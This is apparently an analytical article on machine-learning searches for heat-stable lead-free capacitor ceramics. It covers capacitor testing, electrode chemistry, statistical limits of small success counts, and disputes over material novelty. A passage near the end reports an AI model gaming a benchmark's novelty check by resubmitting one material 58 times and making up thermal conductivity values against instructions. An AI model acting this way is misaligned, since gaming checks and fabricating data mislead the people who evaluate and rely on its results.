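| 7(c)-II | Dielectric ceramic in capacitors rated for at least 125 V AC or 250 V DC | 31 December 2027 |
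| 7(c)-V | Glass in specified uses | 31 December 2027 |
| 7(c)-VI | Ceramics in specified uses, including piezoelectrics | 31 December 2027 |

These dates may change because companies can ask the European Commission to renew an exemption. If they apply in time, the existing exemption stays valid until the Commission decides.

A similar exemption for capacitors below the voltage threshold ended in 2013. The low-voltage chips that make up most of the MLCC market are therefore legally required to be lead-free, and existing products already are. The new ceramics would reduce lead use only if they replaced a lead-containing dielectric in a high-voltage part. For example, TDK's CeraLink capacitors for power converters use lead lanthanum zirconate titanate. Their capacitance rises with voltage and peaks near the operating voltage of several hundred volts, whereas most barium titanate capacitors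 lose capacitance as the voltage rises.

Fan, Qu and colleagues write in *Multi-polar order engineering enables near-ideal efficiency* that lead-based dielectrics dominate high-performance capacitors. That is plausible for capacitors that store and release large pulses of energy, but not for MLCCs in general. Their own lead-free perovskite, a benchmark for replacements in pulsed power, stores 12 joules per cubic centimetre and returns about 95% of the energy. The university has not reported either quantity for SNBTS1 or SNBTS2.

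The ceramics are also unlikely to replace lead in piezoelectrics. A piezoelectric ceramic must keep a strong polarization after the manufacturer aligns it with a high voltage, because that polarization links voltage to movement. Chemists keep a dielectric's permittivity stable across temperatures largely by breaking up long-range polarization, which usually makes it a poor piezoelectric.

### Commercial X7R ceramics as the baseline

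*AI-driven literature mining speeds discovery of heat-stable lead-free dielectric materials* compares the two ceramics with pure barium titanate. Capacitor makers modified barium titanate decades ago to flatten the peak in its dielectric constant, so the useful comparison is with the ceramics in today's X7R capacitors. Those typically have dielectric constants between about 2,000 and 4,000, and the secondary summary's values for the new ceramics, 3,422 and 3,307, are well within that range. If these values are correct, the new ceramics would not make an ordinary X7R capacitor noticeably smaller, even if they meet the X7R specification.

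Losses are harder to compare because the university gives no values for them in its text. Data sheets commonly limit the loss tangent (tan δ) to 0.025 for X7R parts rated at about 50 volts, and allow more for low-voltage parts with very thin layers.

A material with a dielectric constant of 3,400 would be more valuable if its capacitance stayed within 15% of its room-temperature value well above 125°C. In a typical X7R ceramic, capacitance drops above about 125°C because the nearly pure barium titanate cores of the grains have passed their peak dielectric constant. X8R ceramics, which are rated to 150°C, often have constants nearer 2,000. So the highest temperature at which SNBTS1 stays within the 15% limit matters more than how it compares with barium titanate at 125°C.

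Other lead-free ceramics already reach much higher temperatures. The *Supporting information* to *Data-Driven Design of Dielectric Stability* describes models that identify how to process mixtures of barium titanate and bismuth magnesium titanate to meet X9R, which extends to 200°C. Saenkam, Boontakam and colleagues (2026) made a ceramic from bismuth sodium titanate and two strontium-containing titanates. *High-entropy engineered BaTiO3-based ceramic capacitors* (2025) covers barium titanate with many elements mixed in.

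| Material | Temperature range | Variation over that range |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial X7R ceramic | −55 to 125°C | Capacitance within 15% |
| Barium titanate with bismuth magnesium titanate | −55 to 200°C (target) | Capacitance within 15% |
| Bismuth sodium titanate blend | 38 to 310°C | Capacitance within 15% |
| High-entropy barium titanate | −50 to 260°C | Stored energy varies by less than 9% |
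| SNBTS1 and SNBTS2 | Unreported | Unreported |

The rows are not directly comparable because they use different reference temperatures and measure different properties. The industry classes measure change from the value at 25°C. The change is zero at the reference temperature by definition, so that temperature must lie within the stable range. The bismuth sodium titanate blend's stable range starts at 38°C, so its reference temperature must be at least that high. The blend would also need to be stable down to −55°C to earn a class beginning with X. The high-entropy result is for energy stored at high voltage, which can stay nearly constant even if the dielectric constant measured in a weak field changes.

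Still, the table shows that some lead-free ceramics were already stable above 125°C, though combining that stability with a dielectric constant above 3,000 might be new. The university's chart compares both properties with those of lead-free dielectrics from the literature, but it is unclear from the account whether these dielectrics include commercial formulations.

### What a capacitor maker would test next

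The team measured the dielectric constant and dielectric loss at different temperatures, and the university reports no other electrical tests. Both measurements use a small alternating voltage on a bare disc. A working capacitor usually has a steady voltage across it as well, often for years.

**DC voltage.** A steady field pulls the ions towards the limit of their travel, so a small extra voltage moves them less. The Landau model used earlier to explain the peak gives a rough idea of the effect. Its fourth-power term, negligible in weak fields, now matters. The field needed for a polarization P is

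E = P / (ε₀ · εr) + b · P³

where εr is the weak-field constant. Differentiating gives the constant that a small signal measures at that polarization:

1 / (ε₀ · εr,bias) = 1 / (ε₀ · εr) + 3b · P²

A high weak-field constant leads to a larger P at a given field, so the second term grows faster. Take two ceramics with weak-field constants of 3,422 and 2,000, and give both a plausible b of 2 × 10⁹ in SI units:

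| Steady field | Ceramic starting at 3,422 | Ceramic starting at 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,422 | 2,000 |
| 3.3 V/µm | about 1,700 | about 1,540 |
| 10 V/µm | about 760 | about 800 |

An advantage of 71% at zero field shrinks to about 10% at 3.3 volts across a 1 µm layer and disappears at 10 volts. Real relaxors deviate from this simple model, and b differs between materials, so the numbers for SNBTS1 could be better or worse. Without a curve showing how it changes with DC voltage, a dielectric constant of 3,422 is of little use for predicting the capacitance in a circuit.

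A capacitor maker also needs to know a ceramic's breakdown strength, the electric field at which its insulation fails. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU team achieves progress in multiphase polarization regulation* (2026) notes that a high dielectric constant often comes with low breakdown strength and high loss. Ceramics based on barium titanate generally break down below about 35 V/µm. The high-entropy material survived a million cycles at 45 V/µm and 200°C, a far harder test than a weak-field temperature sweep.

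One disc cannot establish a breakdown field, because failure starts at the worst flaw and a larger area is more likely to contain a bad one. Engineers usually describe the scatter with a Weibull distribution, in which the typical breakdown field is proportional to

area^(−1/m)

The exponent m is higher for more consistent materials. Suppose m is 10 and a laboratory tests discs with 3 mm² electrodes. A chip with 300 layers of 1 mm² has 100 times the area. If its layers had the same thickness and quality as the discs, the chip would typically fail at 63% of the discs' breakdown field.

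**Insulation at high temperature.** A charged capacitor slowly discharges through its own ceramic. The time constant is ε₀ · εr / σ, where εr is the dielectric constant and σ is the conductivity, so it does not depend on the part's size. Makers commonly require about 500 seconds at room temperature and 50 seconds at 125°C. For a dielectric constant of 3,422, 50 seconds corresponds to a conductivity of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ siemens per metre. A disc with a conductivity of 10⁻⁶, over a thousand times higher, would discharge in 0.03 seconds, but the leakage would add only 0.005 to its tan δ at 1 kHz. Insulation therefore has to be tested separately from dielectric loss.

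The insulation can also deteriorate over time. Sites without an oxygen ion behave like positive charges, drift towards the negative electrode and gradually make the ceramic more conductive. Makers speed this up with extra heat and voltage, and convert the result to working conditions with

t₁ / t₂ = (V₂ / V₁)ⁿ · exp[(Eₐ / k) · (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

where t is the lifetime at voltage V and absolute temperature T, k is Boltzmann's constant, and n and Eₐ are fitted numbers. With n = 3 and Eₐ = 1 electronvolt, doubling the voltage and raising the temperature from 125°C to 150°C shortens the lifetime about 45 times. A 1,000-hour test would then represent roughly five years at 125°C. The fitted numbers vary between ceramics, so a maker would have to determine them for SNBTS1 from scratch.

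Ferroelectric ceramics lose capacitance as they age because their polarization gradually settles into arrangements that respond less to a small voltage. The loss is a roughly fixed percentage for each tenfold increase in the part's age. At 2% per tenfold increase, a capacitor loses about 8% between ten hours and ten years after it was last heated enough to reset the ageing. This adds to the 15% change its temperature class allows. Relaxors often age more slowly, but the rate for the Seoul ceramics is unreported.

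A layer about 1 µm thick needs several grains across its thickness, so the grains must be about 0.2 µm wide. In barium titanate, shrinking the grains from 1 µm to 0.2 µm can roughly halve the dielectric constant. Relaxors may lose less because their polar regions are only nanometres wide. The firing conditions that give a dense disc can also produce grains several micrometres wide, so a thin layer may not have the same dielectric constant as the disc.

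### Nickel electrodes and the trouble with bismuth

In a multilayer chip the ceramic and the electrodes go through the furnace together. Nickel is cheap, but it oxidises in hot air:

2Ni + O₂ → 2NiO

At 1,300°C, nickel stays metallic only if the oxygen pressure is below roughly 2 × 10⁻⁷ atmospheres, about a millionth of its level in air. Nickel also melts at 1,455°C, so a ceramic that needs 1,450°C to become dense, like the mixed barium titanates in the procedure described earlier, would be impractical with nickel electrodes unless additives lowered its firing temperature.

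Firing with so little oxygen can ruin the insulation. Oxygen leaves the perovskite as a neutral gas, and each atom leaves behind two electrons that can carry current. Makers add small amounts of elements such as manganese or magnesium, which have a lower charge than the titanium they replace and take up these electrons. They then reheat the chips at a lower temperature with slightly more oxygen, enough to refill some of the empty sites without badly oxidising the nickel. The added elements change the temperature curve, so a composition that a model chose for its flat curve may need adjusting.

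The names of the Seoul ceramics don't show whether they contain bismuth and sodium. If they do, using nickel electrodes is a serious problem. Nickel oxidizes unless the oxygen pressure is thousands of times lower than the pressure at which bismuth oxide turns to metal. A perovskite holds its bismuth more tightly than the plain oxide does, but the difference between the two pressures is very large. Any bismuth metal that forms is liquid above 271°C and reacts with nickel, which can damage the electrodes.

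Bismuth and sodium evaporate in the furnace, which can make the ceramic leak current. The amount of extra bismuth and sodium needed to compensate depends on the furnace, firing time and chip size, so a recipe that works for a few discs needs new trials for mass production.

The usual way to avoid the reduction problem is to fire the ceramic in air with silver–palladium or platinum electrodes. Palladium and platinum cost far more than nickel, which matters in a chip with hundreds of electrodes. Adding silver to palladium makes the alloy cheaper but lowers its melting point, which limits the firing temperature. The bismuth-containing ceramics in the table above have the same problem, which is one reason a better temperature curve does not automatically lead to a commercial MLCC.

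Tin could also be a problem because its oxide gives up oxygen more easily than titanium oxide does. The Seoul ceramics contain only 1 or 2 mol% tin, so it is a smaller concern than bismuth would be, but the team would still have to test this by firing the ceramics in low oxygen. The team has not reported doing so or building a multilayer capacitor. The researchers who developed the tungsten bronze mentioned earlier have already made prototype chips with it.

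### What electric vehicles need

Blizovsky suggests that the two ceramics may eventually suit capacitors in electric cars and power electronics, which include several different markets. An electric car contains thousands of MLCCs, most of which run at low voltage in its control computers, displays and sensors. X7R is adequate for many of these, and designers can choose X8R near hot components.

The car industry's qualification standard for passive components, AEC-Q200, covers more than the temperature class. A part typically has to survive 1,000 hours at its maximum temperature with voltage applied and 1,000 cycles between cold and hot, as well as humidity, vibration and bending of the circuit board. Bending can crack the brittle ceramic, and a crack between electrodes can cause a short circuit. The tests apply to finished parts, so a bare ceramic disc cannot qualify.

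Power converters are more demanding. An inverter turns the battery's direct current, usually at around 400 or 800 volts, into alternating current for the motor. At a working field of 10 V/µm, an 800-volt capacitor needs ceramic layers 80 µm thick. Thin-layer technology is much less important at that thickness, but the loss of capacitance under DC voltage is severe. The relevant number is the capacitance at 800 volts and the highest working temperature together, which cannot be calculated from the published weak-field curves.

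Dielectric loss heats a capacitor from within, adding to the heat from its surroundings. Inverters switch thousands of times a second and other converters switch much faster, so even a small loss adds up. *Machine learning and first principles guided design of BaTiO3* lists a high dielectric constant, low loss and stability across frequencies among the requirements for advanced capacitors. The university does not give the frequency it used for its measurements, and a measurement at 1 kHz would miss any loss that appears only at 100 kHz.

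Silicon carbide chips, which are increasingly common in inverters, can run at 175°C or more. Engineers want capacitors very close to them because long connections cause voltage spikes when the current switches. X7R capacitors are rated up to 125°C and X8R up to 150°C. If a capacitor will exceed 150°C, whether from its surroundings or its own heat, the designer needs X9R or a part with its own specification. "Stable at high temperature" could refer to any of these temperature ranges, which determine where in the car a material is useful.

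The largest capacitors in an inverter, which steady the battery voltage, are usually rolls of metal-coated plastic film. A ceramic would also have to compete with these on cost and reliability. When a film breaks down at a weak spot, the thin metal around it vaporises and isolates the fault, so the capacitor keeps working. Common polypropylene films perform poorly above about 105°C, but more heat-resistant films may follow. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *A film capacitor that can take the heat* describes a machine-learning search led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that screened nearly 50,000 chemical structures for film capacitors. The researchers made the three most promising candidates, and one set a performance record.

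## What the result says about the method

Jang's team made two ceramics from its shortlist, and both performed as it had hoped. That is a perfect record but a very short one. If each candidate succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of two successes in two attempts is p². This falls to 5% when

p = √0.05 = 0.224

Statisticians call this 22% the one-sided 95% lower bound, because a success rate any lower would produce the result less than one time in twenty. The result is compatible with any higher rate. For example, if only half of the shortlist worked, two attempts would both succeed a quarter of the time. Five successes in five attempts would raise the bound to 55% and ten in ten to 74%, but a bound of 90% would take 29 in a row.

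Since there are only 37 candidates, the bound can also be stated as a number of good candidates. If K of them are good and the team drew two at random, the probability that both are good is K(K − 1) / (37 × 36). This is 4.2% for K = 8 and 5.4% for K = 9, so at least nine of the 37 should be good, including the two already made.

Both calculations assume independent trials, and SNBTS1 and SNBTS2 differ by only 1 mol% of tin. If the outcomes have a correlation ρ, the chance that both succeed is

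p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

With ρ = 0.5 the lower bound drops from 22% to 9%, and with ρ = 0.9 it drops to 5.5%, close to the 5% for a single trial. Nobody has measured ρ for these ceramics, but it is probably close to 1 because the recipes are so similar. A 5% lower bound corresponds to about two good candidates out of 37, and the team has already made two. The bound also assumes that the team picked the two at random, and the university does not explain how it chose them.

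*AI-driven literature mining speeds discovery of heat-stable lead-free dielectric materials* describes the dielectric constants as high and their stability as excellent, but does not give a threshold for success that the team set in advance. A rule written down before the first firing, such as "above 3,000 at 25°C and within 15% of that up to 125°C", would make clear whether a borderline disc had passed.

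### The missing controls

The search could be good even if the bound is low. If only one in 1,000 recipes in the search space meets the target, a shortlist with a 5% success rate would be fifty times better than chance and useful to a laboratory. But if half of all ceramics similar to SNBT meet the target, the model may have contributed very little. Judging the search therefore requires a comparison with ceramics that the model did not choose.

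The simplest comparison is with random picks from the same family. They should use the same ingredients and pass the same checks on charge and structure, or the model will get credit for what those checks achieve. Two random picks would be too few. Even if both failed, the two successes among the four ceramics would both be the model's picks one time in six if the method of choosing made no difference. With three of each, all the model's picks would succeed and all the random ones fail by chance one time in twenty. Eight of each would allow for a few exceptions, since seven successes against two would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

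Random recipes are easy to beat, however, because ceramicists have known for decades how to broaden a dielectric peak. A harder test would be to give an experienced ceramicist the same 448 papers and ingredient list and ask for eight compositions, without showing them the model's predictions. This is the comparison that matters to a laboratory deciding whether to adopt the method. Whoever measures the discs should not know whether the ceramicist or the model chose them, because they might otherwise re-fire cracked discs from only one group.

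Some of the other 35 candidates would also make good test cases, especially if the team grouped similar recipes and made one from each group. None of this would take long, because discs that need the same temperature can share a furnace, and sixteen temperature sweeps of 100 minutes each take about 27 hours.

The test should also include a few rejected recipes, because a team that makes only what its model recommends never learns what the model missed. *Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Kagome Superconductors YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2* (Albu Mustaf, Sajilesh and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case. Researchers at Rice University, Aalto University and elsewhere screened a family of crystals whose metal atoms form a pattern of triangles and hexagons. They identified YRu₃B₂ as a likely superconductor, a material that conducts without resistance when cold enough. The screen excluded LuRu₃B₂ because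 calculations of the crystal's vibrations suggested that it might be unstable at low temperature. The team made both compounds and found that both superconduct.

The measured temperatures were further from the predictions than the headline result suggests:

| Compound | Predicted transition | Measured transition |
|---|---|---|
| YRu₃B₂ | 3.37 K | 0.81 K |
| LuRu₃B₂ | 1.88 K | 0.95 K |

The predictions were too high by factors of about four and two, and they put the compounds in the wrong order, since the overlooked one was slightly better. A model can therefore rank candidates badly even when two attempts out of two succeed, which matters when a team reports that predictions and measurements follow the same trend. The evidence that YRu₃B₂ is a superconductor is stronger, because another paper from December 2025, *YRu3B2* (2025), also identifies it as one.

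### How new are the ceramics?

A material can be new in several ways. The smallest step is a new proportion in a known mixture. Proportions vary continuously, so new ones are easy to find. A version of SNBT with 1.37 mol% tin would probably be new too, and so would most of the 150 million virtual compositions. A compound whose atoms are arranged in an order that nobody has reported is a bigger step, and a new type of crystal structure is bigger still.

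SNBTS1 and SNBTS2 are small modifications of SNBT, and the university does not claim a new structure for them. It bases its claim of novelty on their performance, which its chart compares with that of earlier lead-free dielectrics. That is sensible for a capacitor material, since a designer cares about how it performs, not whether its formula has appeared before. But the claim depends on how complete the comparison is. The team's data set has 1,202 records, while the Starrydata collection of Murata and colleagues has about 20,000 temperature-dependent data sets, so a better ceramic could be in a paper the team never processed.

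Even careful researchers miss earlier work. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 three-element compounds that large databases list as stable or nearly so. They melted the elements together in an electric arc and examined the products with X-rays. They had relied mainly on the databases' own labels to exclude known compounds, but three of the products turned out to match compounds in older papers. One of them, YSnCu, was in the standard catalogue of known crystals, but another database still listed it as theoretical.

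Only three of the 34 (9%) were unreported compounds that formed an ordered structure predicted to be stable. Ten others had roughly the right crystal structure, but two or more elements predicted to occupy separate sites were mixed at random across them. Eleven each split into several compounds.

The same paper collects results from other groups. Gautier and colleagues attempted 16 predicted compounds from a single chemical family and made 15. Narayan and colleagues attempted 15 sulfides and selenides and made none. These tests are large enough to distinguish the methods, because at 95% confidence the first success rate is above 74% and the second is below 18%. One success, or two from nearly identical recipes, would be compatible with either rate. Di Gianluca and colleagues suggest that Gautier's group did so well because chemists already had good intuition about stable compounds in that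 family. Perovskites are also a well-studied family, so Jang's team may owe part of its success to choosing them.

### The dispute over A-Lab

The argument about what counts as new became heated after November 2023, when Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California announced the first results from A-Lab, a robotic laboratory. Its software wrote recipes based on published papers, robots carried them out, and a program adjusted the recipes that failed. SciTechDaily reported that A-Lab made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days. Gerd Ceder, who led the project, called this a "staggering 71% success rate".

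Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. In their analysis, about two-thirds were more likely to be known, disordered versions of the ordered compounds A-Lab had targeted, and most of the rest had appeared in earlier papers.

Weak X-ray peaks distinguish an ordered crystal from a disordered one. The two have almost the same lattice, so their strong peaks coincide, but when two elements alternate regularly, the repeating unit is larger and extra peaks appear. Di Gianluca and colleagues give the example of Hf₂MoIr, whose predicted structure has a peak at 23.6° from the ordering of molybdenum and iridium. Their sample lacked this peak, so they classified it as a disordered version of that structure. A program that fits only the strong peaks could easily have classified the sample as a success.

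The A-Lab team has since published a correction. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that the correction upholds 36 of 40 reported successes and marks four as inconclusive, for a revised count of 36 compounds from 57 targets, or 63%. One target seems to have dropped out of both original totals. The correction also clarifies that "new" meant new to A-Lab's prediction platform, and that partly disordered versions of a target counted as successes.

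The two sides are partly answering different questions. The robots made most of what the team now says they made. But a chemist who reads "new compound" expects one nobody has made before, and by that standard the original announcement was wrong or at least badly overstated. Di Gianluca and colleagues still describe the success rate as disputed and note that other groups reached conclusions similar to Leeman's.

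The objection about disorder does not apply to the Seoul ceramics. If they are typical mixed perovskites, several elements share the same sites by design, and this disorder probably keeps their permittivity stable as temperature changes. The lesson about definitions is still relevant, because "two new materials" could mean two unpublished recipes, two that outperform everything in the team's data set, or two that outperform everything anyone has published, and each claim would need different evidence.

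### Searches that learn from their own experiments

According to the university's description, the Seoul search ran only once. Active learning would have repeated it, with the team adding each round of measurements to the training data, retraining the model and using it to choose what to measure next.

The best choice for such a loop is often different from the best choice for a single attempt. A common rule is to pick the recipe with the largest expected improvement over the best material so far. If the model predicts a mean μ with an uncertainty s, and the best measured value is m, the expected improvement is

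(μ − m) · Φ(z) + s · φ(z), with z = (μ − m) / s

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ is the area under it to the left of z. Suppose that the best dielectric constant so far is 3,400. A recipe predicted at 3,450 ± 50 has an expected improvement of 54. One predicted at 3,300 ± 400 has an expected improvement of about 115, though its prediction is lower. The second recipe will probably disappoint, but it could be much better, and a failure would teach the model more. *Interpretable machine learning-assisted discovery of BaTiO3-based ceramics with enhanced dielectric constant* used efficient global optimization, the method that made this rule popular, on a closely related problem.

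Xi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Active learning in latent spaces enables rapid inverse design of ferroelectric ceramics*, used a loop of this kind at Xi'an Jiaotong University to search for energy-storage ceramics. Simulating how polar regions rearrange in an electric field is too slow to repeat for every composition, so the team trained a generative model that compresses compositions and polarization patterns into a short list of numbers and can produce new combinations from them. After four rounds of synthesis, the team had made a ceramic based on bismuth sodium titanate that stored about 2.3 joules per cubic centimetre at 20 V/µm and returned about 80% of that energy.

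It is hard to say how much the loop contributed. Xi'an Jiaotong University reports that the same research group reached 6.8 joules per cubic centimetre and 95.1% efficiency in another ceramic, using conventional simulations as a guide. Stored energy rises steeply with the electric field, and the university does not give the field for that figure, so comparing the two results does not show which approach is better. The change from the first round to the fourth is a better measure of what retraining adds.

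A single pass cannot show that change. A loop also corrects for the local laboratory's practices. If a team's discs come out 5% below the published average, the first round reveals the difference and later predictions can allow for it. The loop also adds failures to the training data, which helps offset their scarcity in published papers.

But a loop makes its final success harder to interpret, because the more ceramics a team makes, the better the best one will look. If twenty ceramics were equally good and each measurement had a random error of 3%, the highest reading would be about 5.6% too high on average. A team that runs a loop should therefore report every ceramic it made and remake the best one from fresh powder.

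### Other ways to spend the effort

Some teams took one material much further instead of testing many. The tungsten bronze study that Osama describes had even less data than the Seoul team, with 250 samples for the dielectric constant and 162 for its change with temperature. The researchers reduced 24 candidate descriptors to six, then trained on 70% of the data and tested on the rest, repeating this with 1,000 random splits. The repetition removes the luck of any one split, but the model still has the advantage of similar samples in both the training and test sets. Replacing half the neodymium with bismuth and 1% of the titanium with germanium gave a dielectric constant of 185, a loss of 0.0005 and a drift with temperature within 30 parts per million per degree. The team's prototype chips show that the ceramic can survive being turned into a component, which tests on bare discs can't show.

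*AI streamlines search for new ceramics that generate electricity* (Dehnel and Lucas, 2026) describes how researchers at Penn State prompted a language model to find patterns in decades of published work and list new compositions for piezoelectric ceramics. The researchers assessed the list and concentrated on one composition based on potassium sodium niobate. It produced about 440 picocoulombs per newton, which rose to about 620 when they lined up the grains. A generator containing the material produced about 705 microwatts per cubic centimetre from vibrations and magnetic fields.

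The results are strong, but people chose the composition from the list, and a processing step supplied the last 41%. The published niobates that Yuan and colleagues collected reached 700, so even the final value is within the known range. Comparing the researchers' choices with and without the list would be necessary to separate the model's contribution from theirs.

Discovered Materials' Material Discovery Bench does isolate the models, because general-purpose language models search without human help. Its targets must have a dielectric constant below 10, which is almost the opposite of what a capacitor ceramic needs. The seven models produced more than 500 materials that passed the computed checks. The company then had a language model grade the recipes for making them against a rubric from human specialists. Of the 80 recipes from GPT-5.6 Sol, 65 had critical flaws, 14 were worth trying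 but unlikely to work, and one was plausible. All 43 from Kimi K3 had critical flaws. The company is trying to make the material with the plausible recipe.

The benchmark also shows how an automatic novelty check can fail. In an earlier run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times by describing it with larger and larger repeating blocks, and the check accepted these as different crystals. In another run, the model made up the thermal conductivity in 15 submissions in a row, although the instructions required measured values.

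| Search | How it chose | What it made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul National University | One screen of 150 million compositions | 2 of 37 candidates | Both had high, fairly stable constants |
| Xi'an Jiaotong University | Generative model with retraining | Four rounds of ceramics | 2.3 J/cm³ at 20 V/µm |
| Tungsten bronze study | Models that guided substitutions | A ceramic and prototype chips | Constant of 185, loss of 0.0005 |
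| Penn State | Language model's list, then human choice | A ceramic and an energy harvester | 440 pC/N, or 620 with aligned grains |
| Rice and Aalto | Screen of one crystal family | One predicted compound, one overlooked | Both superconduct below 1 K |
| Material Discovery Bench | Seven language models | First attempt under way | Over 500 computed, one plausible recipe |

### The case for a single pass

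The first advantage of a single pass is that it saves time. Mixing, firing, polishing and measuring a ceramic takes days, and in a loop, researchers need the results of one round before they can choose the next. Four rounds therefore take about four times as long as one, even if each contains only a few discs. Robots can shorten the wait. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) recommends that automated laboratories make dense samples in the shape the measurement needs, which avoids cutting and reshaping. Dielectric discs are already close to that shape, but few university groups have a robotic furnace.

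Other laboratories had already produced the data in the 1,202 records. If each record represents a ceramic that took two working days to make and measure, the full set represents about eleven years of one person's work. The team can also reuse the trained model. To look for ceramics that stay stable up to 150°C instead of 125°C, they would only have to change a filter and rerun the screen, provided that the training curves extend that far.

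A single pass can also test more cleanly than a loop whether data from other people's papers can guide work in a new laboratory. When a loop succeeds in its fourth round, the success may be due to the team's own measurements in the first three. If Jang's team fixed its predictions before firing anything, retraining played no part in the match between predicted and measured curves, and the match is direct evidence that published data can guide such work. The evidence is limited because it comes from two similar ceramics.

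The choice between the two designs need not be permanent, since a single pass can serve as the first round of a loop. But SNBTS1 and SNBTS2 would make poor training data for a second round. They would be only two of 1,204 records, they come from nearly the same spot in the search space, and both matched the model's predictions. Ten ceramics from different parts of the shortlist would be far more informative, even if most of them failed.
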